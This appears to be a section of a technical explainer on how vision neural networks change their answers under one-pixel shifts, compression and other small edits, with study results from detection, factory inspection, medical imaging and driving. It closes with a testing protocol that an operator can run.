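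Researchers tested 45 classifiers and counted a set of video frames as correct only if the classifier got every frame right. The median drop from accuracy on the original frames was 16 percentage points on one collection and 10 on the other. On the first collection, an ordinary ResNet50 fell from 67.5% to 52.5%. Further training on video frames raised these figures to 80.8% and 65.7%, but the gap stayed at about 15 points.

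These drops measure accuracy on the worst nearby frame, not on a randomly chosen one. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best classifiers in related work by Gu and colleagues lost only about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away, mainly because that work used a less strict measure. The worst-frame score is relevant to a system that raises an alarm whenever any frame triggers it, while a system that averages over many frames should do better. Video frames also differ in compression and in the object's pose, so we can't attribute the whole drop to shifts.

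Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, had similar problems. Three detectors lost between 12.5 and 15.7 points of mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises with correct boxes and falls with false ones. They lost more than ten points even when the names didn't count towards the score, so the boxes themselves were unstable.

In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) tested the effect of one-pixel shifts alone. They placed each picture from COCO, a standard detection collection, at four positions in a black frame just large enough for a one-pixel move. They then searched for the position of each picture that gave the best or worst overall score. In the figures below, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

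| Detector | Original score | Worst positions | Best positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

The original scores lie near the middle of each range, so gains and losses would largely cancel if every picture were shifted at random. Nobody could choose the best positions in practice, because finding them requires knowing the correct answers. But the range is wide enough to affect comparisons between detectors. At its worst positions, Faster R-CNN scores below RetinaNet's original result.

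The gap between best and worst was almost as large on aerial photographs, at 4.8 to 5.8 points. Objects in these pictures have no preferred place in the frame, so Manfredi and Wang conclude that photographers' bias is not a major cause.

### Factories, clinics and cars

In factory inspection, a small shift can change a measurement. In *Investigating Shift Equivalence of Convolutional Neural Networks in Industrial Defect Segmentation* (2023), Qu, Tao and colleagues cut three pictures from a photograph of steel, each one pixel below the last. The defect covered 44 pixels, but the network marked 55, 49 and 63. A factory that rejected parts with defects larger than 50 pixels would accept this part based on the second picture and reject it based on either of the others.

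Qu and colleagues point out that a camera on a production line can photograph the same part at slightly different positions because of mechanical deviations. They moved a crop window across test photographs in one-pixel steps and measured how much the predicted area of a defect varied. The area typically deviated by about 10 pixels with a standard network (a variance of 103) and by about 1.6 pixels with one that used their redesigned sampling layers (a variance of 2.4). The test crops came from only a tenth of a collection of 35 photographs of steel, so the exact figures may not hold for other steel.

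In medical image reconstruction, a small average effect from shifts can hide a large effect on a single image. In *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021), Chaman and Dokmanić trained a network to reconstruct knee MRI scans from incomplete measurements and tested it with cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels. On average, the shifted and unshifted reconstructions were almost identical, with a similarity above 0.996 out of 1. But for the worst-affected image, a shift changed the quality by 4.03 decibels, a factor of about 2.5 in squared error. Training on shifted scans reduced this to 0.037 decibels.

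*Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images* reports that convolutional networks gave the same label more often than vision transformers after random shifts of medical images. These shifts could remove up to 7% of the image, so they were much larger than one pixel.

Most clinical evidence comes from repeated photographs, in which the angle, focus and lighting may change along with the position. These studies found larger inconsistencies:

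- Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, tested a skin cancer classifier that performed about as well as dermatologists. At a fixed threshold, it gave conflicting decisions for 24 of 79 lesions with repeated photographs.
- *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy* compares two pictures from the same visit. The classifier chose the same one of three categories for 79% of patients. It called one picture normal and the other precancerous for 23 of 920 patients, or 2.5%.
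- *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* covers eye photographs of premature infants. In 11 of 84 pairs of neighbouring pictures, the probability of disease crossed the threshold of 0.5. One infant accounted for seven of these pairs, with probabilities from 0.015 to 0.892.

Young and colleagues also rotated or mirrored single photographs and changed their brightness or contrast. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma across their test collections was only 0.014, but 16 of the 101 lesions in one collection received conflicting decisions.

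In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) let neural networks steer a real car along rally tracks, with a safety driver ready to take over. Moving the crop of the input image one pixel left or right noticeably changed the car's position on the road and made it struggle with certain turns. This is the most direct observation from driving, but they describe it as qualitative and give no measurements.

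Unlike a classifier, a steering network should respond to position. The input was 258 pixels wide and covered 90 degrees, so one pixel covers about a third of a degree. Tampuu and colleagues note that a crop further to the left should make the car steer more to the right, and that the effect can accumulate over successive decisions. The size of the effect is surprising, and they call it worrying.

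Xia, Fadadu and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* that even a small angular displacement of a sensor can significantly degrade the detection of distant road users. Their system combines data from several sensors, so displacing one misaligns their data as well as shifting an image.

### Common edits to pictures

People who upload photographs often compress or brighten them too. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large encoders, four from OpenAI's CLIP family and two from Meta's DINOv2 family. They used nine edits: JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, defocus, fog, frost, random noise, glass blur and elastic distortion. Elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the picture by different amounts, is the only geometric warp, though glass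 blur also moves pixels locally. They did not test whole-picture shifts, crops or resizes.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the largest CLIP transformer in the test and the larger DINOv2 model, averaged over a range of strengths for each edit.

| Edit | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Elastic distortion | 63.5% | 85.0% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |
| Defocus | 60.1% | 82.2% |
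| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |

Judging by these drops in accuracy, JPEG compression changed at least 3.3% of CLIP's labels on average and 2.0% of DINOv2's.

Liu and colleagues also measured the feature vectors directly. They scaled every vector to length 1 and found the smallest ball that contained the vectors for all tested versions of a picture. A radius of 0 means the edit had no effect, and the maximum is 1. For JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 for a DINOv2 model and 0.084 for a CLIP model of the same design and size. For defocus, DINOv2 had the larger radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP. A model that is more stable than another under one edit can therefore be less stable under a different edit, so stability under shifts has to be tested separately.

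JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of eight by eight pixels, so cropping it by one pixel before saving can change which pixels share a block. A resubmitted photograph may then differ from the first submission in both the position of its contents and its compression errors.

### What an attacker can do

Azulay and Weiss applied the same shift to every picture, but an attacker who controls the framing can search for a shift that changes the network's answer. The attacker only needs to be able to submit pictures and see the answers, without access to the network's weights.

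An attacker who can shift the crop by one pixel has eight shifts to choose from. At least one of them changes DINOv2's label for 6.55% of pictures, and the attack fails on the rest. On a vulnerable picture, a shift chosen at random succeeds about 37% of the time (2.40 divided by 6.55), so two or three attempts are usually enough.

An attacker who doesn't care which picture gets through has a better chance. If 20 different pictures are each vulnerable with probability 0.0655, independently of one another, the probability that at least one is vulnerable is:

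*1 − (1 − 0.0655)²⁰ ≈ 0.74*

An attacker who shifts a picture slightly to change its label can't choose the new label. A change from one breed of terrier to another won't help a prohibited picture past a filter. Someone who can edit the file can also rotate it, blur it or add computed noise, which offers far more possibilities. Small shifts are an easy extra option, and their main advantage is that the picture still looks ordinary.

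A repaired network can resist some attacks that shift the image. In Michaeli and Soudry's tests, polyphase sampling kept XCiT-Small's accuracy at 81.3% under the worst whole-pixel cyclic shift. That result doesn't cover half-pixel shifts, which an attacker can make with ordinary editing software.

### Test failures and official requirements

The failures above occurred in experiments, and none of these studies reports an accident, a wrong treatment or a financial loss from a one-pixel shift in ordinary use. That is only weak evidence that no such harm has happened, because to identify the cause an investigator would have to keep the exact input, shift it and run the same model again.

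Medical researchers have recommended related tests, though their recommendations are not legal requirements. *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening* recommends that developers measure and report robustness on pairs of near-duplicate pictures before anyone uses such a system for clinical decisions. Young and colleagues propose that clinical models' predictions should be robust to the variations in image capture found in routine practice. They noted in 2021 that regulators had already approved AI tools without reports of such evaluations.

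Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It doesn't prescribe a one-pixel test or set a maximum share of answers that may change under one. An industry's technical standards may be more specific, so an operator needs to check those too.

### A test that an operator can run

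The test should start with original picture files from the system's real users. The operator sends them through the same upload, decoding, resizing and cropping steps as in normal use, because a test that begins with prepared 224-pixel pictures would miss mismatches between software libraries.

| Change | How to make it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | Submit the identical file twice | Measures randomness in the system |
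| One-pixel shift at the network's input | Cut two equal windows from the original, far enough apart to differ by one pixel after resizing | Measures sensitivity to framing |
| Larger shifts | Repeat with three and nine input pixels | Shows whether the problem grows with distance |
| One-pixel resize | Enlarge the whole picture by one pixel in height or width | Measures sensitivity to size and interpolation |
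| Resize across a layout boundary | For a vision-language model, use sizes just below and above the boundary, with a nearby control pair | Separates layout effects from pixel effects |
| Natural repeat | Photograph the same scene twice, or use neighbouring video frames | Checks whether the artificial tests resemble real use |

To test shifts, the operator should move a fixed-size crop window in all eight directions, keeping the main object fully in view. Trimming a column from only one side would also change the picture's size, and possibly the resizing factor.

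The number of pictures depends on the precision needed. To measure a rate of about 2.4% to within half a percentage point, the operator needs roughly 3,600 pictures with one random shift each. If the classifier's answer changes for none of 1,000 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The basic results are how often a random shift changes the label and what share of pictures change label under at least one shift. Azulay and Weiss's mean absolute change is also useful, but the operator should report the largest changes too. If the system has a decision threshold, the operator should count how often a shift moves the score across it. If correct labels are available, the report should count right answers that became wrong separately from wrong answers that became right.

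Other systems need different measures. An image search operator can record whether the best match changes and how far the feature vector moves. For a detector, the operator moves the boxes back by the known shift before comparing them. An inspection system should report the spread in measured defect size, as Qu and colleagues do. For steering, Tampuu and colleagues found that the smoothness of a network's predictions on recorded drives correlated with its real driving ability as strongly as the usual error measure did. Smoothness can also be measured without knowing the correct steering.

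The operator should set an acceptable rate of changed classifications before seeing the results, based on the harm a wrong decision could do. Far more changes are acceptable in a photo album than in a cancer screening programme. If the rate is too high, the operator can repair or replace the model, or separately handle pictures whose classifications are unstable.

A vision system can test shifted copies of each picture as it arrives and send the picture to a person if any copy gets a different answer. With DINOv2 and eight one-pixel shifts, this would take nine runs per picture and send about 65,500 of every million pictures to review. Checking only pictures near a decision threshold would take fewer runs, but it would miss large jumps in confident answers. An answer that stays the same across the shifts is more likely to be correct, but it may still be wrong.

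Averaging several predictions can help. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* reports that averaging repeated runs of a network, each with random parts switched off, made medical classifiers more consistent across pictures from the same visit, especially near the boundaries between classes. Manfredi and Wang combined a detector's results from four one-pixel positions, which raised CenterNet's score from 53.0 to 55.2 but took four times the computation. But in Young and colleagues' test, averaging over altered copies didn't make the classifier better at separating melanomas from harmless moles.

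In video, the system can use earlier frames. *Imitation Learning-based Direct Visual Servoing using the Large Projection Formulation* (2024) describes a robot whose detector drew noticeably different boxes in consecutive frames that looked identical. The researchers averaged the boxes over 50 frames, which worked because the objects moved slowly. For faster scenes, *Albireo* (2026) keeps a confirmed object through at most two consecutive missed detections. Keeping it through five or eight lowered accuracy because old boxes stayed on screen after they stopped matching the object.
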